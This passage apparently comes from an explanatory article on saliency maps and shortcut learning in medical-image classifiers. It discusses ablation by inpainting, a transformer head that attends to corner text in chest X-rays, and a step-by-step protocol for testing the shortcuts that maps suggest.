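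To test whether the text was responsible, they replaced the corner in two ways. Filling it with the average pixel value raised the head's attention to the lungs 7.8-fold, but attention to the corner also rose, because a flat grey square stands out from its surroundings. They then filled the corner by inpainting, which extends the nearby texture, and attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the images where the head had favoured the corner and barely changed in the others (a factor of 0.99).

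With the grey fill, the effect on the lungs would have looked much larger, and the result for the corner was in the wrong direction. The choice of fill can therefore distort internal measurements as well as the output. Inpainting gives fairly good evidence that this head attends to something in the corner.

It is not evidence that the network uses the text to diagnose disease, because the network was trained on ordinary photographs and had never made a diagnosis. When the researchers disabled the same head in a transformer trained to diagnose chest X-rays, the predicted label changed in only 10 of 200 images, about equally often whether or not the head favoured the corner. Disabling three such heads changed 20 predictions, again with no sign that images with corner text were more affected.

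Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that testing the output can't reveal the shortcut because other heads carry the same information. They may be right, but it is equally possible that the classifier ignores the text. Removing the text from the image and recording the diagnosis would distinguish the two, because no head can use text that isn't there. The researchers had already made the inpainted images, but they report only the attention on them. Until someone runs that test, the claim that output tests can't reveal this shortcut goes beyond the evidence.

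### Can maps reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

A map can reveal a shortcut if the shortcut occupies a particular region of the image and the person looking at the map recognises it. Both conditions were met when Grad-CAM maps showed that a classifier was using hairstyles to tell doctors from nurses. A metal marker or a line of text in an X-ray would also meet them.

Many shortcuts, such as contrast, aren't confined to one part of the image. Maguolo and Nanni noticed that images in the CheXpert collection had unusually strong contrast, which probably helped their network identify them. If a network relied on contrast, a faithful map might be bright wherever the contrast was strongest, including the edges of the ribs and heart, and a radiologist would see a map of the anatomy.

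Shortcuts in skin images can be hard to identify, even for people who are looking for them. In the 2020 study, Bissoto and colleagues checked for seven likely ones: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches on the skin. They labelled these by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Atlas, and found that none was strongly correlated with malignancy. The researchers suggest that networks may combine many weak cues, but think it more likely that the causes are subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. If they are right, a saliency map could mark exactly the pixels the network relies on, and a viewer would find nothing wrong there.

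Maps can also raise false alarms. Someone who saw the corner-reading head's attention map would probably suspect the classifier of using the text, but experiments so far have not linked the head to any diagnosis. Feature leakage can cause a similar mistake, because gradient maps sometimes mark places where the evidence appears only in other images.

### Maps as hypotheses

A reasonable defence of saliency maps is that they help researchers choose which regions to ablate. Because ablation then tests each choice, the map only has to be right often enough to save work. A gradient map is much quicker to compute than an occlusion map, so even a fairly unreliable one may be worth computing first.

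Ayhan and colleagues' scans are a good example. The expert had outlined fluid and nothing else, so an ablation study based only on those outlines would never have tested the fovea. The maps drew attention to it, and it is small and easy to find, which makes it suitable for removal. A full test would have these steps:

1. Compute maps for one group of images and note places away from the lesions that the maps mark repeatedly.
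2. Describe the suspected feature without referring to the maps, for example "the fovea" or "printed text in a corner".
3. In a second group of images, remove the feature wherever it occurs, including images whose maps don't mark it.
4. Remove control regions of the same size and compare the drops.
5. If possible, add the feature to images without it and see whether the score rises.

Using a second group of images matters because testing many places and reporting the one with the largest drop exaggerates its effect. Including images where the map misses the feature shows how often people relying on the maps would have missed it too. If removing printed text lowers the score by 1.0 whether or not the map marks the text, the maps helped the researchers find a real shortcut but don't show which patients it affects.

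This approach tests only what the maps suggest. A developer who sees only well-placed maps will have no hypothesis and may run no test, which is how a misleading map does the most harm. Auditors should therefore also test common shortcuts, such as labels, tubes and image borders, whether or not a map marks them. For shortcuts that have no location, they can change the contrast of the whole image and run the network again, or test the network on scans from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.
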